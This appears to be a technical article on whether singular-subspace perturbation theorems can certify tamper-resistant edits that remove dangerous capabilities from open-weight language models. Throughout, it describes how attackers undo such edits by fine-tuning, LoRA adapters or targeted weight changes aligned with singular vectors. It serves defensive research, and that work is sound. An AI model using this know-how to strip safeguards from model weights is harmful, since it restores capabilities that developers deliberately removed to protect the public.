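# What subspace perturbation bounds can and cannot guarantee about tamper-resistant model edits

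## What is a tamper-resistant edit, and what would a guarantee about it say?

A language model consists of a fixed procedure for computation and a very large collection of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. Most of the weights are in matrices. A layer of the model takes a list of numbers $x$, multiplies it by a weight matrix $W$, and passes the result on. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, define an open-weight model as one whose weights are publicly available for download. They avoid the looser term "open source" because most such releases leave out the training data and pipeline.

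Nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, contrast two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o after outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Whoever runs an open-weight model can also switch off the filters that screen prompts and answers. Any lasting protection therefore has to be in the weights, and even there, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), safeguards are much easier to remove from an open-weight model than from a closed one.

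A developer can edit a model's weights before release to remove a piece of knowledge or a skill. The edit is tamper-resistant to the degree that it is hard to undo. Developers can also train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but this leaves the underlying capability in the weights, as Proud and Fram (2026) point out in *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models*, and a small amount of further training can uncover it.

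The attacker, who has the released weights and wants to recover the removed knowledge, usually fine-tunes the model. This involves running the model on examples of the desired behavior, computing a loss (a number that is large when the outputs are far from the examples), and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Each shift is called an update. Fine-tuning that restores what an edit removed is called relearning, and it can take far less data than learning the first time. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) quotes an explanation from Jain and others (2023) that fine-tuning typically adds a thin "wrapper" over a model's capabilities but rarely changes the capabilities themselves, so a little more fine-tuning brings them back.

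An attacker need not train every weight. A low-rank adapter (LoRA) leaves $W$ frozen and trains a correction to it, which *Bayesian-LoRA* (2026) writes as

$$\Delta W = \frac{\alpha}{r}BA,$$

where $B$ has $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scaling factor. The rank $r$ is the number of independent directions the correction can use. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns and $r=16$, the adapter has 131,072 trainable numbers, against 16.8 million in the full matrix. After training, the attacker can add $\Delta W$ to $W$ and has an ordinary model again. So for present purposes an adapter is a change to $W$ like any other, except that its rank is small.

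### Singular values and two ways to measure a change

The size of a change to a matrix depends on how one measures it, and the natural tool is the singular value decomposition. Every matrix factors as $W = U\Sigma V^\top$: a rotation (perhaps with a reflection), then a stretch along perpendicular axes, then another rotation. The columns of $V$ are the right singular vectors, which are perpendicular input directions. The columns of $U$, the left singular vectors, are the output directions to which $W$ sends them. The stretch factors in $\Sigma$ are the singular values. Take

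$$W=\begin{pmatrix}6&-4\\8&3\end{pmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,0)$ comes out as $(6,8)$, which has length 10, and $(0,1)$ comes out as $(-4,3)$, which has length 5. The two outputs are perpendicular, since $6\cdot(-4)+8\cdot 3=0$. That makes the singular values 10 and 5, the right singular vectors $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and the left singular vectors $(0.6,0.8)$ and $(-0.8,0.6)$. (The example is rigged. In most matrices the right singular vectors do not lie along the axes.)

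The operator norm of a matrix is its largest singular value, here 10, which is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch any input. The Frobenius norm is the square root of the sum of the squared entries, here $\sqrt{125}\approx 11.2$, which is also the square root of the sum of the squared singular values. The two norms are equal for a rank-one matrix, but they can differ greatly for large matrices. For example, a matrix with 4,096 singular values all equal to 1 has operator norm 1 and Frobenius norm 64.

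When two singular values are equal, any perpendicular pair of vectors in the plane they share can serve as singular vectors, so the matrix determines the plane but not the individual vectors. A singular subspace is the space spanned by a chosen group of singular vectors.

Suppose now that a piece of dangerous knowledge reaches this little layer as the input $(0,1)$. The developer can remove it by setting the singular value 5 to zero, which gives

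$$W'=\begin{pmatrix}6&0\\8&0\end{pmatrix}.$$

The edited layer maps $(1,0)$ to the same output as before and sends $(0,1)$ to zero. The edit has size 5 in either norm. It has rank one, so a rank-one adapter can undo it.

### What the edit has to achieve

It is easy to satisfy half of what a developer wants. Setting every weight to zero removes the dangerous skill for good, along with everything else, and releasing the model unedited preserves all the useful skills. Proud and Fram put both demands into one condition. Write $\theta_0$ for the original weights and $\theta$ for the edited ones. In simplified notation, the edit should then satisfy

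$$D(\theta,\theta_0)\le\epsilon
\quad\text{and}\quad
P_f\bigl(\rho(a(\theta))\bigr)\le\tau\ \text{ for every attack } a \text{ within budget } B \text{ and every format } f.$$

The left-hand condition limits $D$, the damage to retained skills, to $\epsilon$. In the right-hand condition, $a(\theta)$ stands for the weights after the attack, and $P_f$ is the model's performance on the target skill when the evaluator asks in format $f$. The condition covers every format because a model can fail to produce an answer and still pick it out of a list. The function $\rho$ stands for rounding: people train models in high-precision arithmetic and run them in lower precision, and small changes can vanish on the way. After the worst attack in the budget, target performance must still be at most $\tau$. (None of the existing methods that Proud and Fram tried met their requirements.)

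Proud and Fram's attacker has full access to the weights and may fine-tune the model or directly delete a chosen direction from the weight matrices. In *A Few Steps Further*, Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues (2026) specify that full access lets an attacker who fine-tunes the model choose the data, objective, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and number of updates. Their standard is easier for the defender to meet in one respect, because an attack succeeds only if the model also keeps its general capability. Under Proud and Fram's condition, an attack that restores the skill counts even if it ruins the rest of the model.

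### Recovery time and certificates

The budget $B$ needs a unit. Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026), in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models*, count updates. They first fix an attack protocol $A$, which specifies the trainable weights, the optimizer, the rule for step sizes and any random sampling of data. Let $\theta_t$ be the weights after $t$ updates and $L$ the loss on the attacker's data. In slightly changed notation, the recovery time is

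$$T_\delta(\theta;A)=\min\{t:\ \mathbb E[L(\theta_t)]\le\delta\},$$

the number of updates after which the expected loss is at or below a threshold $\delta$. It is infinite if that never happens.

In the toy layer, suppose the attacker's only example is the input $(0,1)$ with the desired output $(-4,3)$, and the loss is half the squared distance between the actual and desired outputs. The loss starts at 12.5. Each update of plain gradient descent with step size $\eta$ multiplies the distance by $1-\eta$. A threshold of $\delta=0.125$ corresponds to a distance of 0.5, a tenth of the distance at release. With the same edit, data and algorithm, the recovery time is 230 updates for $\eta=0.01$, 22 for $\eta=0.1$ and 1 for $\eta=1$.

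So a recovery time belongs to an attack as much as to a model, and a guarantee has to deal with more than one attack. Rosati and colleagues define a certificate as a lower bound on the recovery time of the fastest attack in a stated family $\mathfrak A$:

$$B(\gamma(\theta))\le\inf_{A\in\mathfrak A}T_\delta(\theta;A).$$

$B$ now denotes the proved bound rather than a budget, and $\gamma(\theta)$ is a quantity computable from the released weights, such as a singular value. The inequality must hold for every model in a stated class.

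A certificate guarantees that every attack in a given family needs at least a certain amount of effort, so it bounds the attacker's least effort from below. An experiment can only bound it from above, by finding an attack that works. If an attack succeeds after 22 updates, for example, the minimum is at most 22. Failed attacks don't establish a lower bound, however many there are, because an untried attack may still succeed quickly.

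According to Casper and colleagues, papers that propose defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning examples, while the best resistance that outside testers have confirmed is around several hundred steps. These figures aren't directly comparable, since 300 steps at 32 examples per step is 9,600 examples. *TamperBench* (2026), a toolkit for testing such defenses, makes the same comparison using steps for both figures, and notes that studies differ in their attacks, threat models and metrics. The timing also favors the attacker because, as Zloczower and colleagues stress, the defender commits to a defense before release and the attacker picks a training budget afterwards.

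A certificate can be correct but useless if its family of attacks leaves out the one that matters. For gradient descent on the toy layer with step sizes of at most 0.1, "at least 22 updates" is a correct certificate, but it offers no assurance against an attacker who sets the step size to 1. The family is also narrow in the threat model of *Gradient Immunity* (2026), where the provider freezes or encrypts a small safety-critical part of the weights and the attacker trains only the rest. A bound proved for that attacker would not carry over to one who can change all the weights.

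### Weight change, updates and computing cost

"Effort" in the definition of a certificate can mean at least three things, and bounding one does not bound the others.

A *weight-change certificate* is a lower bound on the size of the change that any successful attack must make to the weights. In the toy layer, an attack succeeds if it brings the second column of the matrix from zero to within 0.5 of $(-4,3)$, a vector of length 5. Any change that does so has norm at least 4.5, whatever optimizer or dataset the attacker uses, and even if the attacker sets the weights by hand. *Dual-Space Smoothness for Robust and Balanced LLM Unlearning* (2025) calls the quantity that such a certificate bounds the "relearn margin" and proposes a training method to enlarge it, though training for a larger margin does not prove how large it is.

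An *update certificate* is a lower bound on recovery time, as in the definition of Rosati and colleagues. A minimum weight change does not by itself give such a bound. In the toy layer, the attacker must move the weights by at least 4.5, whether that takes 230 updates or one. Converting this distance into a number of updates requires a limit on how far a single update can move the weights, but the attacker chooses the step size.

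A *compute certificate* is a lower bound on the total computation an attack requires, which is the closest measure of the resources an attacker uses. The number of updates is a poor proxy for total computation, because a single update may use one example or a million, and the attacker may do other work before the first update. Rosati and colleagues count only the updates that follow this preprocessing, and say that a bound on computation would have to account for the preprocessing separately. Casper and colleagues remark that even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, so a large number of updates does not necessarily mean a large amount of computation.

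### The cap that retraining sets

None of these certificates can be arbitrarily large, because an attacker with enough computing power can train a capable model from scratch. Proud and Fram conclude that no change to the weights makes recovery impossible; a developer can only make it require a lot of computation.

A compute certificate that covers all attacks can't exceed the compute needed to get the capability some other way. An update certificate can't exceed the number of updates in a training run that starts from random weights, because an attacker can overwrite the released weights with random ones and train from there. Retraining also limits a weight-change certificate, since the retrained weights are a finite distance from the released ones, but the size of the edit sets another limit that will often be much lower. The developer's original weights have the capability, and they differ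 from the released weights by exactly the edit. A weight-change certificate covers every possible change, including undoing the edit, so it can't exceed the edit's size even if the attacker doesn't know the original weights. In the toy layer, the edit has size 5 and the certificate is 4.5, which is close to the limit.

Some papers include the cap on the attacker's resources in the threat model. Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, exclude attackers with the resources to train from scratch or to distill the model (train a new model on its outputs). *Gradient Immunity* restricts the attacker to far fewer resources than the original training used, on the ground that an attacker with more could train or repurpose a separate model and leave the protected one alone. The cap therefore depends on the substitute that takes the fewest resources,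 which may be to repurpose another open-weight model that nobody edited.

Even under this cap, a safeguard could be very hard to remove. The 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, quoted by O'Brien and colleagues, describes open weights as a component that most actors could not afford to develop themselves. Tse and colleagues write that tamper-resistant training aims to make removing a safeguard take effort closer to full retraining than to a few steps of fine-tuning.

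### Where turning subspaces come in

Classical theorems of linear algebra limit how far a matrix's singular subspaces can rotate when the matrix changes by a given amount. They therefore also give a lower bound on the size of the change needed to rotate a subspace by a given angle. If undoing an edit requires such a rotation, the theorems directly yield a weight-change certificate. With further assumptions about the attacker, they may also yield an update or compute certificate.

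Fine-tuning disturbs singular vectors. *LoRA vs Full Fine-tuning* (2024) compares the singular value decompositions of weight matrices before and after training. It finds that low-rank adapters tend to introduce new singular vectors among those with the largest singular values, whereas full fine-tuning makes smaller changes to existing ones. The effect depends on the adapter's rank $r$. A LLaMA2-7B model fine-tuned on mathematics with $r=2048$ had no such new vectors.

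An attacker may not need to turn any subspace. In the toy layer, the edited matrix $W'$ and the original $W$ have the same singular vectors, so undoing the edit only restores a singular value. A theorem about turning subspaces gives no bound there, although the argument from norms gives a bound of 4.5. The question is therefore which edits and attackers allow such theorems to supply a certificate of any of the three kinds.

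## How far can singular vectors and subspaces turn when a matrix changes?

Principal angles measure how far a subspace turns when a matrix changes. Comparing the spanning vectors directly does not, because different vectors can span the same subspace. Let the columns of $U$ and $\tilde U$ be orthonormal bases (perpendicular vectors of length 1) of two $k$-dimensional subspaces. The singular values of $U^\top\tilde U$ lie between 0 and 1 and are the same for every choice of bases. The principal angles $\varphi_1,\dots,\varphi_k$ are the angles between 0° and 90° whose cosines are these singular values.

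The only principal angle between two lines is the ordinary angle between them. Two different planes through the origin in three-dimensional space share a line, so one of their principal angles is zero, and the other is the angle at which the planes meet.

The theorems bound the sines of these angles. Let $\sin\Phi$ be the diagonal matrix with the sines on its diagonal. Its operator norm is the sine of the largest angle, and its Frobenius norm is the root of the sum of the squared sines. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020), a monograph, proves that

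$$\|\sin\Phi\|=\|\tilde U_\perp^\top U\|=\|\tilde U\tilde U^\top-UU^\top\|,$$

where $\|\cdot\|$ is the operator norm and the columns of $\tilde U_\perp$ span everything perpendicular to the second subspace. The middle expression measures how far the old subspace sticks out of the new one, and the proofs below work with it.

### Singular values are stable, singular vectors are not

Write $E$ for the change to a matrix, whoever made it. Weyl's inequality limits how far the singular values can move:

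$$|\sigma_i(W+E)-\sigma_i(W)|\le\|E\|\quad\text{for every } i,$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the $i$-th largest singular value. It needs no further assumptions. In the toy layer of the previous section, an edit of operator norm 5 took a singular value from 5 to 0, which is as far as the inequality allows.

Singular vectors obey no such rule. O'Rourke, Vu and Wang (2013), in *Random perturbation of low rank matrices*, give the example

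$$W=\begin{pmatrix}1+\epsilon&0\\0&1-\epsilon\end{pmatrix},\quad E=\begin{pmatrix}-\epsilon&\epsilon\\\epsilon&\epsilon\end{pmatrix},\quad W+E=\begin{pmatrix}1&\epsilon\\\epsilon&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The singular values are $1+\epsilon$ and $1-\epsilon$ both before and after the change, but the leading singular vector turns 45°, from $(1,0)$ to $(1,1)/\sqrt2$, however small $\epsilon$ is. The change has norm $\sqrt2\,\epsilon$, which is tiny compared with the matrix but comparable to the gap of $2\epsilon$ between the two singular values.

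That distance is the spectral gap. For the $k$ largest singular values, it is $\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}$. A group in the middle of the list has a gap on each side, and the bounds use the smaller one. Some theorems use the gap between singular values of the original matrix, which the text below calls the original gap. Others use the mixed gap, which is the distance from the original singular values inside the group to the changed ones outside it. Overlooking this difference often leads to mismatched comparisons between bounds.

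### Why the gap is in the denominator

The oldest of the theorems concerns symmetric matrices. A symmetric matrix $M$ has perpendicular eigenvectors, which are directions that $M$ only stretches, shrinks or flips. The factor for each direction is its eigenvalue, and the singular values are the absolute values of the eigenvalues. In 1970, Chandler Davis and William Kahan published four theorems about such matrices, called the sin θ, tan θ, sin 2θ and tan 2θ theorems (listed in Li's *Relative Perturbation Theory*). People who cite "Davis–Kahan" nearly always mean the sin θ theorem. The original paper is hard to read, and *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians* (Yu, Wang and Samworth, 2014) quotes a textbook on its "impenetrability", but the proof for matrices takes only a few lines.

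Let $u$ be an eigenvector of $M$ with eigenvalue $\lambda$, and let $w$ be an eigenvector of $M+E$ with eigenvalue $\tilde\mu$, where $E$ is also symmetric. Then

$$w^\top Eu=w^\top(M+E)u-w^\top Mu=(\tilde\mu-\lambda)\,w^\top u,
\qquad\text{so}\qquad
w^\top u=\frac{w^\top Eu}{\tilde\mu-\lambda}.$$

If $u$ belongs to the chosen group and $w$ lies outside the new group, then $w^\top u$ measures how much of the old direction lies along $w$, outside the new subspace. The numerator measures how strongly the change couples the two directions, and it cannot exceed $\|E\|$. The denominator is the difference between their eigenvalues. When that difference is small, even a weak coupling moves a large part of the old direction outside the new subspace.

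The same calculation works for whole subspaces. Let the columns of $U$ be the eigenvectors of $M$ in the group, with their eigenvalues on the diagonal of $\Lambda$. Let the columns of $\tilde U_\perp$ be the eigenvectors of $M+E$ outside the corresponding group, with eigenvalues $\tilde\Lambda_\perp$. The theorem assumes that the eigenvalues in $\Lambda$ all lie in some interval and that those in $\tilde\Lambda_\perp$ all lie at least $\Delta>0$ outside it, or the other way round. With $X=\tilde U_\perp^\top U$, the identity becomes

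$$\tilde U_\perp^\top EU=\tilde\Lambda_\perp X-X\Lambda.$$

Subtracting a multiple of the identity from both matrices changes no eigenvector, so one can center the interval at zero and write it as $[-\beta,\beta]$. Then $X\Lambda$ has norm at most $\beta\|X\|$, and $\tilde\Lambda_\perp X$ has norm at least $(\beta+\Delta)\|X\|$. The right-hand side therefore has norm at least $\Delta\|X\|$. Since $\|X\|=\|\sin\Phi\|$, this gives the Davis–Kahan bound:

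$$\|\sin\Phi\|\le\frac{\|EU\|}{\Delta}\le\frac{\|E\|}{\Delta}.$$

The Frobenius norm can replace the operator norm throughout. For the $k$ largest eigenvalues, $\Delta$ is the mixed gap $\lambda_k-\tilde\lambda_{k+1}$.

The bound is weaker without the assumption about intervals. If eigenvalues inside and outside the group alternate along the line but always stay at least $\delta$ apart, the bound becomes $\pi\|E\|/(2\delta)$. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, note that $\pi/2$ is the best possible constant.

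The quantity $\|EU\|$ can be much smaller than $\|E\|$, because it measures only the change's effect on inputs in the chosen subspace. A large change that affects only inputs outside that subspace does not turn it, as long as $\Delta$ stays positive.

### From eigenvectors to singular vectors

Weight matrices are rarely symmetric and often not even square. In 1972, Wedin, in *Perturbation bounds in connection with singular value decomposition*, proved a bound for general matrices that has the sin θ theorem as a special case. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ be the $k$ leading left and right singular vectors of $W$. If the mixed gap $\delta=\sigma_k(W)-\sigma_{k+1}(W+E)$ is positive, then

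$$\max\{\|\sin\Phi_U\|,\|\sin\Phi_V\|\}\le\frac{\max\{\|EV\|,\|E^\top U\|\}}{\delta}\le\frac{\|E\|}{\delta}.$$

Both $EV$ and $E^\top U$ have to appear because the left and right singular vectors depend on each other. Adding 0.1 to the top right entry of $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, does not change the output for the input $(1,0)$, so $EV=0$, but the leading right singular vector still turns by 3.8°. *Community Detection from Aggregated Relational Data* (2026) restates the theorem in the Frobenius norm, with a joint bound for both sides. The square root of the summed squares of both sets of sines is at most the square root of the summed squares of both numerators, divided by the gap.

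A mixed gap is awkward for anyone who has to state a bound in advance, since it depends on the changed matrix. Weyl's inequality gets rid of this dependence. The changed $\sigma_{k+1}$ is at most the original one plus $\|E\|$, so whenever $\|E\|$ is smaller than the original gap,

$$\max\{\|\sin\Phi_U\|,\|\sin\Phi_V\|\}\le\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1}-\|E\|}.$$

O'Rourke and colleagues use a simpler bound, $2\|E\|/(\sigma_k-\sigma_{k+1})$, which needs no condition on $E$. If $\|E\|$ is at most half the original gap, the mixed gap is at least half the original gap, which explains the factor 2. If $\|E\|$ is larger, the bound exceeds 1 and holds trivially because a sine is at most 1. For a group in the middle of the list, their bound is $4\|E\|$ divided by the smaller of the two neighboring gaps.

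### The Yu–Wang–Samworth variant

Yu and colleagues wanted a bound with only the original gap because statisticians usually know, or assume, something about the original matrix and nothing about the eigenvalues of its noisy version. (They found papers that had used such a bound without justifying it.) Take the eigenvectors of a symmetric matrix from the $j$-th to the $l$-th, $d=l-j+1$ of them, and suppose that the original gap

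$$g=\min(\lambda_{j-1}-\lambda_j,\ \lambda_l-\lambda_{l+1})$$

is positive. A group at either end of the list has a gap on one side only. Then, for every symmetric $E$,

$$\|\sin\Phi\|_F\le\frac{2\min(\sqrt d\,\|E\|,\ \|E\|_F)}{g}.$$

Wang, in *Variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem*, sketches a proof that shows where the factor 2 comes from. Let $\tilde u_i$ be a new eigenvector from the group, and let $p_i$ be the part of it outside the old subspace. Every original eigenvalue outside the group is at least $g$ away from $\lambda_i$, so multiplying $p_i$ by $\lambda_iI-M$ lengthens it by a factor of at least $g$. This gives

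$$g\|p_i\|\le\|(\lambda_iI-M)\tilde u_i\|=\|E\tilde u_i-(\tilde\lambda_i-\lambda_i)\tilde u_i\|\le2\|E\|.$$

One $\|E\|$ comes from applying the change to the vector, and the other from the eigenvalue's shift, which Weyl's inequality bounds by $\|E\|$. Summing the squares over the $d$ vectors and taking the square root gives the $\sqrt d$.

The choice of norm in the numerator can matter a lot. A change with 4,096 singular values all equal to 0.01 has Frobenius norm 0.64, but for $d=16$ the other term, $\sqrt{d}$ times the spectral norm, is only 0.04. For a low-rank adapter whose rank is at most $d$, the Frobenius norm never exceeds that term.

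For singular vectors the variant takes a different form:

$$\|\sin\Phi_V\|_F\le\frac{2(2\sigma_1+\|E\|)\min(\sqrt d\,\|E\|,\ \|E\|_F)}{\min(\sigma_{j-1}^2-\sigma_j^2,\ \sigma_l^2-\sigma_{l+1}^2)},$$

and the same bound holds for the left singular vectors. The squares appear because the proof applies the symmetric result to $W^\top W$, whose eigenvectors are the right singular vectors of $W$ and whose eigenvalues are the squared singular values. Changing $W$ by $E$ changes this product by at most $(2\sigma_1+\|E\|)\|E\|$.

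This form gives a loose bound for singular vectors whose singular values are much smaller than the largest. Suppose the largest singular value is 10 and the vector of interest has singular value 1, with neighboring singular values 2 and 0.5. For small changes, this form gives a bound of about $53\|E\|$, while the bound of O'Rourke and colleagues for a middle group is $8\|E\|$.

The printed theorem sets the square of the singular value after the last nonzero one to $-\infty$, which makes the gap below the group infinite. The edited toy layer has singular values 10 and 0, so this convention would give a bound of zero, implying that no change could turn the layer's leading singular vector. The squared value should be 0 here, because an infinite gap is right only if no singular vectors remain outside the group on that side.

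### The same change to two matrices

Adding 0.1 to both off-diagonal entries of $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ is a change of operator norm 0.1 to a matrix whose eigenvalue gap is $g=1$. The eigenvectors turn by an angle $\varphi$ that satisfies $\tan2\varphi=2(0.1)/g$, so $\varphi=5.7°$ and $\sin\varphi=0.0985$. The new eigenvalues are 2.0099 and 0.9901. The Davis–Kahan bound on $\sin\varphi$ is $0.1/(2-0.9901)=0.0990$, which is very close to the exact value.

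The same change to $\mathrm{diag}(1.05,1)$, where the original gap is 0.05, turns the leading eigenvector by 38°, an angle with a sine of 0.615. The new eigenvalues are 1.1281 and 0.9219, so the Davis–Kahan bound on the sine is $0.1/(1.05-0.9219)=0.781$.

Both matrices are symmetric and have positive eigenvalues before and after the change, so their singular vectors are their eigenvectors and all the bounds apply to the same angle.

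| | diag(2, 1) | diag(1.05, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| True sine | 0.0985 | 0.615 |
| Davis–Kahan or Wedin, mixed gap | 0.0990 | 0.781 |
| Original gap minus size of change | 0.111 | does not apply |
| Yu–Wang–Samworth, eigenvectors | 0.200 | 4.00 |
| Yu–Wang–Samworth, singular vectors | 0.273 | 4.29 |

In these two cases the Davis–Kahan bound is exactly $\tan\varphi$, because the coupling between the old and new directions is $0.1\cos\varphi$ and the bound replaces it with 0.1. This makes the bound very close for the small angle and looser for the large one.

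The Yu–Wang–Samworth bound of 4 is useless, since a sine never exceeds 1. The Davis–Kahan bound does better because it uses the new eigenvalues, and this change happens to widen the gap between them from 0.05 to 0.206. Someone who knows only the original matrix and the size of the change can't count on that. Adding $\mathrm{diag}(-0.1,0.1)$, a change of the same norm, turns $\mathrm{diag}(1.05,1)$ into $\mathrm{diag}(0.95,1.1)$ and rotates the leading eigenvector by 90°, from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$. No bound based only on the original gap and the norm could rule this out, so the weakness isn't really specific to the Yu–Wang–Samworth variant.

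### Upper bounds that the worst case attains

All of these theorems give only upper bounds on how far vectors and subspaces can turn, so they don't imply that a change of a given size turns anything. For example, adding 0.1 times the identity to either matrix leaves every eigenvector unchanged, but the Yu–Wang–Samworth bounds for eigenvectors are still 0.2 and 4.

Some changes rotate eigenvectors as far as the Davis–Kahan bound allows. Yu and colleagues rotate the eigenvectors of $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ through an angle with sine $\epsilon$ and keep the eigenvalues. The change has norm $2\epsilon$ and the eigenvalue gap used in each bound is 2, so the Davis–Kahan bound is exactly $\epsilon$ and their own is $2\epsilon$. They also show that the factor of 2 in their bound can't be removed in general, using the change from $\mathrm{diag}(3,1)$ to $\mathrm{diag}(2-\epsilon,2)$. This change has norm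 $1+\epsilon$, just over half the gap, so their bound is $1+\epsilon$. The leading eigenvector jumps from $(1,0)$ to $(0,1)$, which gives a sine of 1. It jumps because the two eigenvalues change order, not because either eigenvector rotates.

The theorems also imply that turning a subspace until its largest principal angle has sine $s$ takes a symmetric change of operator norm at least $sg/2$ when the group consists of the largest eigenvalues. For a symmetric two-by-two matrix, one can calculate how much this bound understates the true minimum. If $v$ and $w$ are the new eigenvectors, then $w^\top(M+E)v=0$, so $w^\top Ev$ must cancel $w^\top Mv$, which has size $g\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$. The smallest change that turns the leading eigenvector by $\varphi$ therefore has norm $g\sin\varphi\cos\varphi$, up to 45°. Beyond that the minimum stays at $g/2$, because a change of this size can make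 the two eigenvalues equal, and then every direction in the plane is a leading eigenvector.

For small angles, the smallest change that can turn the vector that far is about twice the minimum the bound guarantees. For example, turning the leading eigenvector of $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ by 5.7° takes a change of at least 0.098, while the bound guarantees only 0.049. At 90°, the true minimum equals the guaranteed one.

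The calculation amounts to $\sin2\varphi\le2\|E\|/g$, the two-dimensional case of Davis and Kahan's sin 2θ theorem, which also needs only the original gap. Yu and colleagues explain that statisticians don't use it because $\sin2\varphi$ is small when $\varphi$ is near 90° as well as near zero, so a small value doesn't show that the vector has turned only slightly.

### Sharper bounds for random noise

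The changes that attain the bounds all line up with the eigenvectors of the matrix they change. In high dimensions, random noise almost never does. If $u$ and $v$ are fixed unit vectors and $E$ is an $n\times n$ matrix of random signs, then $u^\top Ev$ is a sum of many independent terms that mostly cancel. Its typical size is about 1, while $\|E\|$ is about $2\sqrt n$. The coupling $w^\top Eu$ in the Davis–Kahan argument is a quantity of this kind, except that $w$ depends on $E$. According to *Fast exact recovery of noisy matrix from few entries* (2025), a series of papers by Vu and coauthors uses the fact that strong coupling is improbable when $E$ is random and the original matrix has low rank.

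O'Rourke and colleagues assume a "concentration" property: for any fixed unit vectors $u$ and $v$, the probability that $|u^\top Ev|$ exceeds $t$ falls off exponentially in some power of $t$. The entries of $E$ need not be independent, and a random orthogonal matrix qualifies. For the leading singular vector of a matrix of rank $r$, and noise with independent, bounded entries of mean zero, their result is

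$$\sin\varphi\le C\left(\frac{\sqrt r}{g}+\frac{\|E\|}{\sigma_1}+\frac{\|E\|^2}{\sigma_1g}\right)$$

with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, if the constant $C$ and the gap $g$ are large enough. The first term has $\sqrt r$ where the classical bound has $\|E\|$, which grows like $\sqrt n$. The intuition is that a rank-$r$ matrix acts on only $r$ dimensions, so the noise should matter only as much as an $r$-dimensional random matrix would.

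They also ran a simulation with $n=400$, a matrix of rank 2 with largest singular value 200 and gap 8, and a noise matrix of random signs. The noise has norm about 40, five times the gap, so the classical bound $2\|E\|/g$ is about 10. In nearly all of 400 samples the sine was at most 0.2, a turn of less than 12°. (Even the new bound doesn't explain this fully. Its three terms come to roughly 0.18, 0.2 and 1 before the constant.)

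A deliberately chosen change can turn the leading singular vector of the same matrix much further than the noise does. The matrix has singular values 200 and 192. Lowering the larger by slightly more than 4 and raising the smaller by 4 swaps their order, which turns the leading singular vector by 90°. This change has about a tenth of the noise's norm.

Tran and Vu put the alignment into the bound itself instead of assuming it away. Consider the $k$ largest eigenvalues of a symmetric matrix, with original gap $\delta=\lambda_k-\lambda_{k+1}$. Let $u_1,\dots,u_m$ be the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues go down to about half of $\lambda_k$, and let $x$ be the largest value of $|u_i^\top Eu_j|$ among them. If $4\|E\|\le\delta\le|\lambda_k|/4$, then

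$$\|\sin\Phi\|\le24\left(\frac{\|E\|}{|\lambda_k|}\log\frac{6\sigma_1}{\delta}+\frac{m^2x}{\delta}\right).$$

A version for rectangular matrices has an extra factor of $\sqrt2$. The advantage of the bound is that it divides $\|E\|$ by the eigenvalue $\lambda_k$, which may be much larger than the gap, and divides only $x$ by the gap. For random noise, $x$ grows no faster than $\log n$. However, the constants are large. Under the stated conditions, the logarithm is at least 3.2, so the first term alone makes the bound useless unless $\lambda_k$ is more than about 76 times $\|E\|$.

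This theorem holds for any symmetric $E$ that meets the gap condition, whether it is random or chosen by an adversary. But an adversary can couple $u_k$ directly to $u_{k+1}$, as the off-diagonal change of 0.1 did in the two-by-two examples. Then $x=\|E\|$, and the improvement over Davis–Kahan disappears.

Tran, Vishnoi and Vu (2025), in *Spectral Perturbation Bounds for Low-Rank Approximation with Applications to Privacy*, use the same method to bound how far $M_k$, the best rank-$k$ approximation to $M$, moves when $M$ changes. Their motivating case is a data holder who protects privacy by adding noise to a sensitive matrix and publishing a low-rank approximation of the result. If $M$ has no negative eigenvalues and the change $E$ is symmetric with $4\|E\|\le\delta$, then $M_k$ moves by at most $c\|E\|\lambda_k/\delta$, where $c$ is a constant below 7. A refined bound is $\|E\|+m^2x\lambda_k/\delta$,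 up to logarithmic factors.

In one of their examples, the ten largest eigenvalues run from $10n$ down to $n$, the next is $n/2$, and the rest are 1. Under Gaussian noise, an older bound limits the change in the rank-10 approximation to order $n$, while theirs limits it to order $\sqrt n$. As with the bound on angles, the first result covers deliberately chosen changes as well as random ones, but the refined one helps only if $x$ is small.

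Structure can also give better bounds when the change is not random. Damle and Sun (2020), in *Uniform bounds for invariant subspace perturbations*, bound how far each row of the eigenvector matrix moves. The rows can move much less than the subspace as a whole turns when the eigenvectors and the change are both spread evenly over the rows. They also construct adversarial changes that attain their bounds.

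A certificate that covers every change up to a given size must use the worst-case bounds, whose guarantees depend on the original gap. The random-noise bounds imply that turning a subspace takes a much larger change, but an attacker's change need not satisfy their assumptions. Its entries need not be independent or have mean zero, and it need not be small compared with the gap. The attacker can compute the singular vectors of the released weights and choose a change that couples exactly the directions that matter. Ordinary fine-tuning also falls outside the assumptions, even if the attacker never computes a singular vector, because each update depends on the current weights and on data that the attacker selected.

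## What do the bounds guarantee for an edit to one linear layer?

The theorems in the previous section limit how far a change of a given size can turn a subspace. *Demystifying Manifold Constraints in LLM Pre-training* (An, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses Wedin's theorem this way to limit how far one training update can turn the leading singular vectors of a weight matrix. A certificate instead requires a lower bound on the size of any change that turns a subspace by a given angle.

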